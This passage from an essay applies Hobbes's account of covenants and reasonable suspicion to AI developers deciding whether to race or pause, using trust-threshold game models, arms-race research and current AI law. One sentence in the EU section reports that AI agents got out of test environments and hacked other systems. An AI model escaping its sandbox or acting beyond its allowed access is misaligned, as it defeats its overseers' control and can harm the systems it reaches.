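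Worsnip's sportsman example doesn't fully answer this. It shows that a person can consistently have selfish reasons for making a commitment and other reasons for keeping it, but not that Hobbes's people can act on those other reasons. Worsnip thinks that earlier scholars have already refuted the claim that Hobbes's people act only from self-interest. The dispute therefore depends on Hobbes's psychology. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes never overcame this difficulty. By the time of *Leviathan*, he argues, Hobbes could explain the wrongness of breaking a contract only as imprudence, although people commonly believe that a contract can bind them against their own considered interest.

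### What Ben owed during the raids

If Taylor and Warrender are right, Ben's duty begins to require action in the eleventh year without any new agreement. If Worsnip is right, Ben has no duty to keep the laws of nature until he joins a commonwealth, even though the raids have ended. He can join tacitly by accepting its protection. Worsnip cites chapter 26, where Hobbes says that the laws of nature become actual laws once a commonwealth exists "and not before".

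Ben's position during the ten years also depends on whether his duty was suspended or absent. If it was suspended, he needed an excuse for each year he did not act on it, and he should have kept checking whether the excuse still held. If he had no duty, he needed no excuse, and someone else would have to show that he had since acquired a duty.

Hobbes's words favour a suspended duty. He says that the laws of nature oblige "always" in conscience and that people must constantly endeavour to keep them. His only condition for acting on them is that others will keep them too, not that anyone has made a covenant. The remark in chapter 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hobbes may deny that something is properly a law without denying that people ought to do it. The duty to seek peace applies wherever there is hope of peace, even without security, so it was not suspended when Ann proposed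 the watch, and Ben should at least have answered her.

The text is less clear about why Ben owed Ann an answer. Self-preservation explains most of what Hobbes says and doesn't require anyone to know God's commands. But if self-preservation is the basis of the duty to work for peace, Ben's duty is only as strong as his interest in peace. Suppose he was well armed during the raids and made good money by buying stolen cattle cheaply. On Lloyd's reading he still had to answer Ann, while on Nagel's he had to only if the raids endangered him too. Hobbes would insist that they did, since even the strongest man is vulnerable when he sleeps.

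A leading AI developer might be in a similar position if it profited from the lack of an agreement to slow down. It could truthfully say that its rivals gave it no security, and so continue training. If its duty of restraint is only suspended, it should meanwhile help create the security it lacks, for example by working on ways for developers to check one another's training runs. If it has no such duty, it needs to do this work only when doing so serves its own interests.

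## How much doubt justifies refusing to go first

Hobbes lets Ben stay out of Ann's field if he reasonably suspects that she will not do her part in return, but he never says how likely that has to be. Ben has some doubt whether he puts the chance at 5% or 95%. Game theorists can work out how much doubt should change his decision if they know how good or bad each outcome would be for him.

### The trust threshold

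Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back or race without seeing the other's choice. One of them gets a payoff of *R* if both hold back, *T* if it races while its rival holds back, *P* if both race, and *S* if it holds back while its rival races. It assigns probability *p* to its rival holding back.

If it holds back, it can expect *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*. If it races, it can expect *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when

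*p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*).

*R* − *T* is the cost of racing against a rival that was in fact holding back, and *P* − *S* is the cost of holding back against a rival that raced. If both are positive, we can rearrange the inequality to get the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is the better choice:

*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

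Suppose *R* = 10, *T* = 8, *P* = 3 and *S* = 0. The developer loses 2 by racing when its rival holds back and 3 by holding back when its rival races, so the threshold is 3/(2 + 3), or 0.6. If it thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back, it should hold back too. At 50% it should race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

Now suppose inspectors could detect a breach within weeks, so that the careful developer could resume training before it fell far behind. If this early warning raises *S* to 2, holding back by mistake lowers the developer's payoff by only 1, and the threshold falls to 1/3. The developer then needs less trust in its rival to hold back, even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before.

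The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) states an equivalent condition as odds in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. For holding back to be the better choice, the odds that the other side will attack must be lower than the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. With the original payoffs, the threshold is 2 to 3, or a 40% chance that the rival races.

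### When trust or suspicion makes no difference

The threshold exists only if *R* exceeds *T* and *P* exceeds *S*. If *T* rises to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better by 2 when the rival holds back and by 3 when the rival races, so the developer should race even if it is certain the rival will hold back.

Writers on AI disagree about whether *T* exceeds *R*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each side's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a side that pauses alone loses security at once, while the danger from misaligned AI comes later. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that it is better described as a trust dilemma (another name for an assurance game). Because both sides would be much better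 off without the race, they could still cooperate even if verification were "far from perfect".

Two chief executives have said that they are in the second situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes their exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. If they meant it, *R* exceeds *T* for both companies. But a chief executive risks very little by saying this when no competitor has offered to pause.

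In the opposite case, *S* exceeds *P*. If *S* is 4 and the other payoffs keep their original values, the developer does better by holding back even against a rival that is certain to race, so no amount of suspicion would give it a reason to race. This might be true of a safeguard that costs little and mainly protects the company that adopts it.

If *T* exceeds *R* and *S* exceeds *P*, each developer wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Trust then makes matters worse, because a developer will race if it is confident that its rival will hold back.

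### Going first in full view

Unlike these developers, Ann will know what Ben did before she chooses. If he stays at home, he can't expect her help, so *T* doesn't affect his decision.

Suppose Ben's crop is worth 30 sacks of grain and he can bring in 20 alone. Working a week for Ann loses him the equivalent of 3 sacks. He ends up with 27 if he goes first and she repays him, 17 if he goes first and she doesn't, and 20 if he refuses. He should go first if the probability that she repays him is at least (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*), which is (20 − 17)/(27 − 17), or 3/10. The developers' original payoffs also give a threshold of 0.3, half of what each needed when neither could see the other.

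Hobbes treats the first performer as the party in danger, and Ben does risk losing three sacks by going first. But going first openly can give the other party a reason to follow, while two parties who choose without seeing each other's choice can only guess what the other will do. How likely Ann is to follow depends partly on whether she reasons like the Foole.

The advantage of going first also depends on the other side reading the move correctly. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a game in which the second player responds in kind to what she thinks she saw, but sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. If she makes that mistake 10% of the time, the developers' threshold rises from 0.3 to about 0.33. At 50%, the threshold is 0.6 and going first has lost its advantage. If she makes the mistake more than 70% of the time, no amount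 of trust would justify going first.

This may be a serious problem for AI developers. A rival can see that a company has not released a model, but may not be able to tell whether the company has stopped training or is training in secret.

### How small doubts grow

So far we have taken *p* as fixed. But a rival's choice depends partly on what it expects of us, and Schelling asked whether this could turn a small doubt into a large one. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to.

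Schelling first gives each player a fixed chance of attacking when he should not, whether from madness, a hidden motive or an accident. Both players know both chances. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, being attacked by surprise is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. With these payoffs, a player does better by attacking only if the chance that the other will attack is above 50%.

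If both chances are 20%, neither player attacks on purpose, and fear adds nothing to the original danger. If one player's chance is 80%, the other attacks to forestall him, and the first player, expecting this, attacks too. Schelling had expected the two fears to reinforce each other gradually, but in this version they either don't change the players' decisions or make attack certain.

He then found a way that fears do build up by degrees. Suppose each side has a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber. As one side becomes more afraid, it sets its system to respond to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. The other side then has more to fear and does the same. Two developers that had each resolved to resume training at the first hint of a breach could frighten each other in this way even if neither had broken its word.

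Schelling concludes that making your rival safer from you can be in your own interest. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that fear can also spread without false alarms. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. A country that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a loss greater than any possible cost of building, so either country would arm if it were sure the other would. A country that arms alone gains a small advantage, and only a country whose cost is below that advantage would arm whatever its rival did.

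Suppose the loss is 10, the advantage is 0.1, and the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Only about 1.1% of possible countries are then committed to arming. But a country with a cost of 0.2 will also arm, because it faces a 1.1% chance of losing 10. Including such countries raises the share that arm to about 2.3%, which leads countries with slightly higher costs to arm too. The share rises to 3.7%, then 5.2%, and reaches 100% after about 25 rounds of this reasoning. Both countries are then certain to arm, although it is very unlikely that either was committed to arming.

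Fear makes an arms race certain only if the costs of arming are distributed in a particular way. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a country's cost is *c* or less, and let *d* be the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain, however small the advantage from arming alone, if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost. If countries with low costs are rare enough, the spread of fear can stop partway, and it cannot start if everyone knows one country's costs. The result therefore requires each side to be very unsure how reluctant the other is. That may be true of some AI developers, but it isn't obviously true of companies whose leaders talk to the press every week.

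In the same model, talk can nearly eliminate the arms race. Baliga and Sjöström let each country send a message before it decides, at no cost and with nobody to enforce it. Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, so one might expect them all to claim to be peaceful and none to believe the claim. But there is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, in which the messages are informative:

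- Countries with the lowest costs of arming say they are doves, and then arm.
- Countries with slightly higher costs say they are hawks. They arm unless the other country also says it is a hawk.
- The great majority, with higher costs still, say they are doves. They stay unarmed if the other country says the same.

The countries in the middle care most about matching what their rival does. Calling themselves hawks provokes any dove into arming, but it lets them know what the other side will do. It also separates them, the countries through which fear would have spread, from those that call themselves doves. When committed racers are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls close to zero.

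These messages are no more binding than the words Hobbes thought too weak, and a few of the countries claiming to be doves are lying, as Hitler was when he signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935. The messages still work because most countries would gain nothing by lying. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk is useless when the problem is false alarms, or when both sides would rather race whatever the other does. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages.

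### A first step of the right size

If Ben can't rely on Ann's word, he might learn more from watching her take a risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd works out how large the risk has to be and finds that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

His model has two rounds. In each, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. A trustworthy player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it cheats a cooperator, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other cheats it. An untrustworthy player gets 2 for cheating a cooperator but 1 for mutual cooperation. Each first-round payoff is one of these values times a number that represents how much is at stake.

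Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. If they met only once, a trustworthy player would cooperate only if that chance were at least one in two, so nobody would cooperate. With two rounds, an untrustworthy player could cooperate first to win the other's confidence and cheat later. Pretending lowers its first-round payoff by the first-round multiplier, whatever the other player does. It raises its second-round payoff by 2 if the other is trustworthy, an average gain of 2/3. So an untrustworthy player will not pretend if the multiplier is above 2/3.

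A trustworthy player also takes a risk by cooperating first. It gains the multiplier if the other player is trustworthy and loses the same amount if not, so with a one-in-three chance of trustworthiness it loses a third of the multiplier on average. In return it can expect 2/3 from the second round, so the risk is worthwhile as long as the multiplier is below 2. The first step must therefore be between two thirds and two times the size of the second. If the players trust each other less, the first step has to be smaller, but Kydd argues that some size always works.

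Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. Over 18 sessions, they paired players at random and made some trustworthy and others untrustworthy by paying them differently. They told each player only the odds that the other was trustworthy, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round multiplier ranged from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players guessed whether the other was trustworthy. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both cooperated and nothing if the other player cheated.

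Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes they accounted for nearly 85%, but fewer players were willing to cooperate. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were in between.

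But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the odds of meeting a trustworthy player were one in three, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Contrary to Kydd, low initial trust remained a considerable obstacle. The players moved at the same time in each round and had only a dollar or so at stake, so the experiment tests how people build trust but doesn't put anyone exactly in Ben's position. Still, it suggests that people often want more assurance than the calculation requires, perhaps because they don't fully believe good evidence.

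### AI race models with uncertain rivals

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race in which several teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In the model, the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's progress. For example, a team that learns a rival is close behind may cut safety to stay ahead. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, the teams choose only once, so the model can't show what happens when one team sees another stop.

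Of the recent, more detailed models, the easiest to compare with the trust threshold is a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses this game. Unsafe work advances a company 1.5 steps per round, safe work advances it 1, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices also add to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end.

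*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how companies fare if each must be always safe or always unsafe. If an always-unsafe company has less than a 51.5% risk of losing everything, it does better than a safe one whatever its rival does. If the risk is above 92.1%, the safe company does better whatever its rival does. Between those figures, safety is the better choice only if the rival is likely enough to be safe too. The paper's payoffs imply that this probability must be above roughly 0.68 when the risk is 60%, 0.40 when it is 70% and 0.19 when it is 80%.

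Two developers could therefore trust each other equally and still choose differently because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The choice also depends on who suffers from an accident. In this game, an accident ruins only the company that cuts corners. If it ruined the careful company as well, *S* would fall along with *P* and always stay below it, so a developer that was sure its rival would race would gain by racing too, however high the risk.

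*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also considers the size of the winner's advantage. It assigns a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 minus that advantage for losing safely. When the advantage is small, a country that stops loses little by coming second.

Fudenberg and Koh's model deals most directly with Hobbes's question. Two firms decide when to stop developing a technology, and as long as either continues, there is a risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. Each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops, and neither knows which type the other is. When a firm stops, its rival finds out only after a delay. They describe three levels of trust:

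- If trust is low, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- If trust is moderate, rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever.
- If trust is high, it becomes worthwhile to stop first. The chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the minimum for this zone, that chance is at most one in four.

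When trust is moderate, more than one outcome is possible, so a developer may have enough trust for a joint stop and still have good reason to race if it expects its rival to race.

Faster detection can also make things worse before it makes them better. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and, if we measure time in years, a continuing race ends in disaster after one year on average. If a firm needs more than about 2.3 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the two can still stop together, because waiting to see what the other does is too dangerous. If it needs between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Below about seven months, a firm can stop first because its rival will soon notice and follow.

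The example shows that some improvements in monitoring may fail to help, but the figures depend heavily on the example's assumptions. In the model, stopping is permanent and removes the danger completely. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the danger remained after both firms stopped, a severe risk that was no longer growing could not end the race, because the firms would face the same risk whether or not they stopped.

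These models are all about whether a rival will stop, but a developer or country might also worry about what a rival would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a game in which one state privately knows whether it would use a decisive lead in AI to violate another's sovereignty. A state could be confident that its rival was training carefully and still fear what the rival would do if it won, so inspecting safety practices would not be enough to remove that fear.

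### What the models leave out of "reasonable"

Hobbes asks whether a suspicion has a good basis, but the trust threshold depends only on how strong the suspicion is. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that the level of mistrust in their model can be the true probability that a player is bad, or the probability that her opponent assigns to it "for whatever reason". If Ben gives Ann a 20% chance of repaying him, he should stay at home by this calculation, whether his estimate comes from seeing her hire herself out for that week or from disliking her family.

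The threshold also does not depend on when the suspicion began. Suppose Ben thought on Friday that Ann was only 25% likely to do her part in return, but shook hands anyway. By Monday nothing has changed. He is below his threshold of 30%, so he would do better to stay at home, but Hobbes would hold him to his promise because his fear is not new. Now suppose that Ben was 90% confident on Friday and that a remark of Ann's on Sunday brought him down to 60%. Hobbes might release him because he has a new reason for doubt, even though he would still do better to go.

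A developer's own greed can also raise its threshold. Suppose the company finds a way to make more money from a lead, which raises *T* in the original payoffs from 8 to 9.5. The threshold then rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, so a company that is 80% sure of its rival should now race, although it has learned nothing new about that rival. For Hobbes, the extra profit is a temptation to break an agreement and does not make the company's suspicion reasonable. But if the rival finds out, it may reasonably become more suspicious.

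It is harder to say how Hobbes would judge the fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Once the fear has fully spread, each country correctly expects the other to arm, though neither has done anything to deserve suspicion. If the two had made no agreement, Hobbes would probably accept this fear as evidence that they lacked sufficient security. If they had agreed not to arm, he could answer that each knew of the other's possible fears when it promised, so those fears are not a new cause for refusing to perform.

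Most of these models also take the payoffs as given, while Hobbes requires people to seek peace wherever they have hope of it. If Ben is only 25% confident in Ann, he could ask her to leave something worth three sacks with him until she has done her week. If she failed to come, he would keep it and be no worse off than if he had refused to help, so his threshold would fall from 30% to zero. Ben might have good reason to stay at home without such a pledge, but his suspicion would be harder to call reasonable if he had never asked for one.

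## Whether AI developers are in a state of nature

Ben needs a pledge from Ann only because their valley has no court. AI developers have courts above them, but it is less clear whether any court or government could make all of them slow down. If one could, Hobbes's rule about suspicion would not apply to an agreement to slow down.

Hobbes discussed both kings, who have no superior, and trading companies, which do. A developer has something in common with each.

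### Kings and trading companies

Hobbes offers kings, who face each other like gladiators, as an example to readers who doubt that anyone ever lived in a state of nature. But he adds in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that by staying armed kings uphold "the industry of their subjects", so their independence does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler. A farmer who guards his barn all night is too tired to plough in the morning, whereas a king can pay a few subjects to guard the border while the rest plough. That may be why Hobbes never argued that kings should submit to a ruler of their own.

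Like Hobbes's rival kings, competing developers keep people at work. Their staff earn good salaries and their customers get better models, so by Hobbes's reasoning their rivalry might be no more urgent to end than that of kings. But Hobbes assumes that the subjects are safe within their borders, so his reasoning would not cover a race that ended in an accident affecting everyone.

In chapter 22, Hobbes says that only commonwealths are subject to nobody but their own representative. Every other organised body is subject to a sovereign, including the companies of merchants that traded abroad in his day. He says merchants incorporate to become the only buyers of their goods in one country and the only sellers in another, which he calls a "double monopoly". The sovereign's letters and the ordinary laws limit what a company may do. If it breaks the law, the sovereign can fine it or dissolve it,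 and Hobbes considers dissolution a capital punishment for an artificial body.

On this account a company is not in the state of nature, however much its managers fear its rivals. It may still have a good deal of freedom, since subjects may do as they think best wherever the sovereign has made no rule. Hobbes says that this liberty depends on "the silence of the law". It differs from the right of nature because the sovereign can still make a rule, and meanwhile its courts will enforce lawful agreements. The two may look the same to managers deciding how fast to train a model, because nobody is giving them orders on the matter.

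Modern companies complicate this picture because they operate in many countries. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) notes that a multinational is not subject to a single sovereign, and so may be a particular threat to the state. Hobbes partly answers this concern by holding that whoever enters another sovereign's dominion is subject to all its laws. A company that sells in three countries therefore has three sovereigns rather than none, though perhaps none of the three can control everything it does.

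### Beitz's four conditions

The political theorist Charles Beitz examined a similar comparison in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Sceptics had used Hobbes to argue that states have no moral duties to one another, since none can rely on the others to reciprocate. Beitz replied that international relations resemble Hobbes's state of nature only if four things are true:

- States are the only actors.
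- They are roughly equal in power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- Each can order its internal affairs independently of the others' internal policies.
- Without a superior to enforce the rules, none can reliably expect the others to comply.

He thought all four were false of the world in 1979. They are a useful test for developers too, because each, if true, removes something that might otherwise keep rivals out of Hobbes's state of war.

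If states, or companies, are the only actors, there is nobody to mediate between them or share their risks. Beitz pointed out that states are made up of people, and that people in different states can have common interests and press their governments to cooperate. The same is true of AI companies. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked for competitors, and together they asked for something that no competitor would do alone.

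According to Beitz, equality in Hobbes's argument prevents anyone from ending the war by conquest and makes it too risky for anyone to try to improve matters. Parties much stronger than the rest may be able to take that risk safely, and if so, they may have a duty to take it.

The leading developers are close together. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier another Google model had taken first place. The best Chinese models are some months behind. None of the leaders is clearly far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. But these developers are equal as competitors, whereas Hobbes meant that people are equal because the weakest can kill the strongest. A developer that falls from first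 place to third has lost business, and it can try again with its next model.

Developers are not very independent of one another either. Google competes with Anthropic, but has also invested in it and supplies it with computing power. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and most developers use Nvidia's chips. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a disaster at one company could frighten the investors and customers of all the others. Chinese developers also rely on American hardware. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

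Beitz argued that parties who depend on one another have shared interests as well as opposed ones, so self-interest can lead them to cooperate. This seems right about AI developers cooperating to prevent accidents, but it is less clear that self-interest would lead them to agree to slow down, because investors who would lose money in an accident might also lose money in a slowdown.

Beitz's last condition matters most here. He thought Hobbes overstated the need for enforcement, since settled habits can also give people reliable expectations. States, for example, follow the rules of the Postal Union without a world police force. Hoekstra explains why such habits are unlikely to develop among Hobbes's individuals. People learn to reciprocate when their first dealings carry little risk, but in the natural condition those dealings may be a matter of killing or being killed, and the same two people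 may never meet again. Developers, by contrast, deal with one another for years, and a bad bargain rarely puts one out of business.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking companies could slow AI to a safe pace without a government. In its model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Once the more advanced company's technology passes the safe level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The prospect of both racing later can give each a reason to go slowly now. At intermediate levels of risk, however, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so the companies could settle into either. The model suggests that restraint is possible without a superior, but a developer would still need some reason to think that its rival was playing the pacing equilibrium.

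Expectations can also differ from one restraint to another. Developers have published safety policies for several years and can reasonably expect their main rivals to keep doing so. They have far less experience of slowing down together. Beitz placed international relations between the state of nature and domestic society, and developers seem to belong somewhere between the two as well.

### What the law can compel

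California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, although they can amend them if they give reasons. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. In Hobbes's terms, the state can hold a developer to rules that the developer has largely written for itself.

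New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so they may help officials catch a careless company without reassuring its rivals.

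On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hobbes requires a punishment to be greater than the expected gain from breaking the rule. For the smallest company in the law's top tier, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. A fine that size may be enough to make the company file a report on time, but if New York had a rule against training a more profitable model, the fine would do little to stop the company from breaking it.

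The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it thought it had an even chance of getting away with a breach, that fine would still outweigh any gain below €300 million.

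The Commission may soon test these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so would not cover such testing. If they are right, Europe can compel a good deal from a company once it offers a model for sale there, but much less while the company is still developing it.

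None of these laws limits how fast developers may train. Moses adds that nothing sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that California does not require developers to undergo audits. These gaps may be temporary. On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, and emergency shutdown. Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. The recommendations themselves do not compel anyone.

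It is also uncertain whether the federal government or the states will have final authority over AI developers. Moses notes that a task force at the US Department of Justice is targeting California's AI laws. Just Security describes a White House policy framework that aims to discourage Congress from overseeing frontier development while overriding state rules on it. Hoekstra points out that Hobbes thinks any division of sovereignty either is a state of war or threatens to become one quickly. American experience suggests that he was too pessimistic, since courts regularly settle such disputes and companies obey state laws in the meantime. But a developer cannot yet count on its rivals being under the same state rules in two years.

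A national law would help, provided it covered every serious competitor. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator thezvi discusses a federal bill on catastrophic risks that critics accuse of killing open-source AI. He replies that in practice it would put strong and expensive requirements on closed frontier laboratories and no restrictions on open models. If so, a closed developer could still have some reason to fear a competitor that released its models openly.

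### When the sovereign forbids the covenant

Suppose the American developers signed a contract with each other to delay their next training runs. If a court would enforce it, suspicion of the others would not excuse any of them from delaying. But American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts do not enforce illegal agreements, so the sovereign might void the covenant rather than enforce it.

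Hobbes was suspicious of private agreements of this kind. In chapter 22 he calls a league a connection of people by covenants. He says leagues among subjects are mostly unnecessary, because subjects can obtain their rights through the sovereign, and that they "savour of unlawful design". He would have understood why a government might object to a private treaty among its largest technology companies.

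On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Hobbes allows that actions, and even silence, can be signs of a contract, so a series of public statements could be signs of one too. But several executives can favour the same policy without promising one another anything.

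An arrangement that firmly bound its rivals would reassure a developer most, but it would also look most like the agreement that the subscribers allege in their suit. A developer can defend itself by saying that nobody promised anything, but then it has no promise to rely on.

The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both may be right, about different kinds of work. Companies can exchange methods for testing models without limiting what anyone can buy, but agreeing to delay their products does limit it, and claiming to have acted for safety may not protect them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that it would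 lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected a defence based on the claim that competition itself was harmful.

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption meant for safety could also shelter a cartel, and Hobbes's merchants would have sought one. Guidance would tell developers which conversations are legally safe, but it probably would not make a slowdown agreement enforceable in court.

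Developers can instead ask the government to set a limit for all of them. American courts generally protect joint lobbying by competitors from antitrust claims. Hobbes also says that a thousand men may lawfully join in a petition to a magistrate, but that if all of them come to present it they are "a tumultuous assembly", because one or two would be enough. He could have accepted the 1,224 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" if only a few of the signatories presented it.

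Hobbes's complaint that leagues are unnecessary assumes that the sovereign already provides what their members want from them. A government that stopped developers from agreeing on a slower pace, and set no pace itself, would leave them without the security of either an agreement or regulation. Hobbes would still not say they had returned to the state of nature. He holds that subjects remain bound as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them, and a government that chooses not to regulate training still has that power.

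### American and Chinese developers

No authority can make both American and Chinese developers keep to a common pace. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and says that only financial and physical constraints limit either. This was already an exaggeration for the companies when he wrote in June, because SB 53 was in force. It is a fair description of the superpowers, and he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between them.

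Chatham House attributes the deadlock to two things: the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its industry when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The argument about the United States seems weaker, since domestic law cannot slow a Chinese competitor, and a government that feared the race would want an agreement that could. The argument about inspections is harder to answer, because China would have to reveal secrets before it knew whether the agreement would last. Neither country signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that six other governments and ten companies joined in November 2026.

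Chinese and American developers that sell their models in Europe are both subject to the AI Act, so they have a common power over them in that market. But the European Union cannot stop them from training models at home.

The United States has a different kind of influence, through its control of chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably, but it does not make the United States a common power. Hobbes requires a common power to have right as well as force, and China has never given the United States a right to govern its companies. The rule also does not restrain American developers. It is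 closer to the behaviour Hobbes describes in chapter 17, where kingdoms try to weaken their neighbours for their own security.

But each government has authority over its own companies. If the two governments agreed to limit training, each could enforce the limit at home. An American developer would then not need to trust a Chinese one, but the governments would have to trust each other. Hobbes thinks leagues between commonwealths are lawful, and useful while they last. He says a league whose members nobody can compel remains valid only while "there ariseth no just cause of distrust". This wording also supports the view that covenants without a common power can be valid at first and become void when a new cause of fear appears.

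Hobbes's account also affects who may cite distrust of China as a reason not to pause. In September 2026, Axios reported this view from the US Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". In chapter 18, Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to judge what peace and defence require. A company that says it must race to defend its country is therefore making a judgment that Hobbes leaves to its government. The Treasury is part of that government, and a company may cite its remark as a reason for the country not to pause. But the remark is not an order to race, so each company remains free to slow down.

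### How well the description fits

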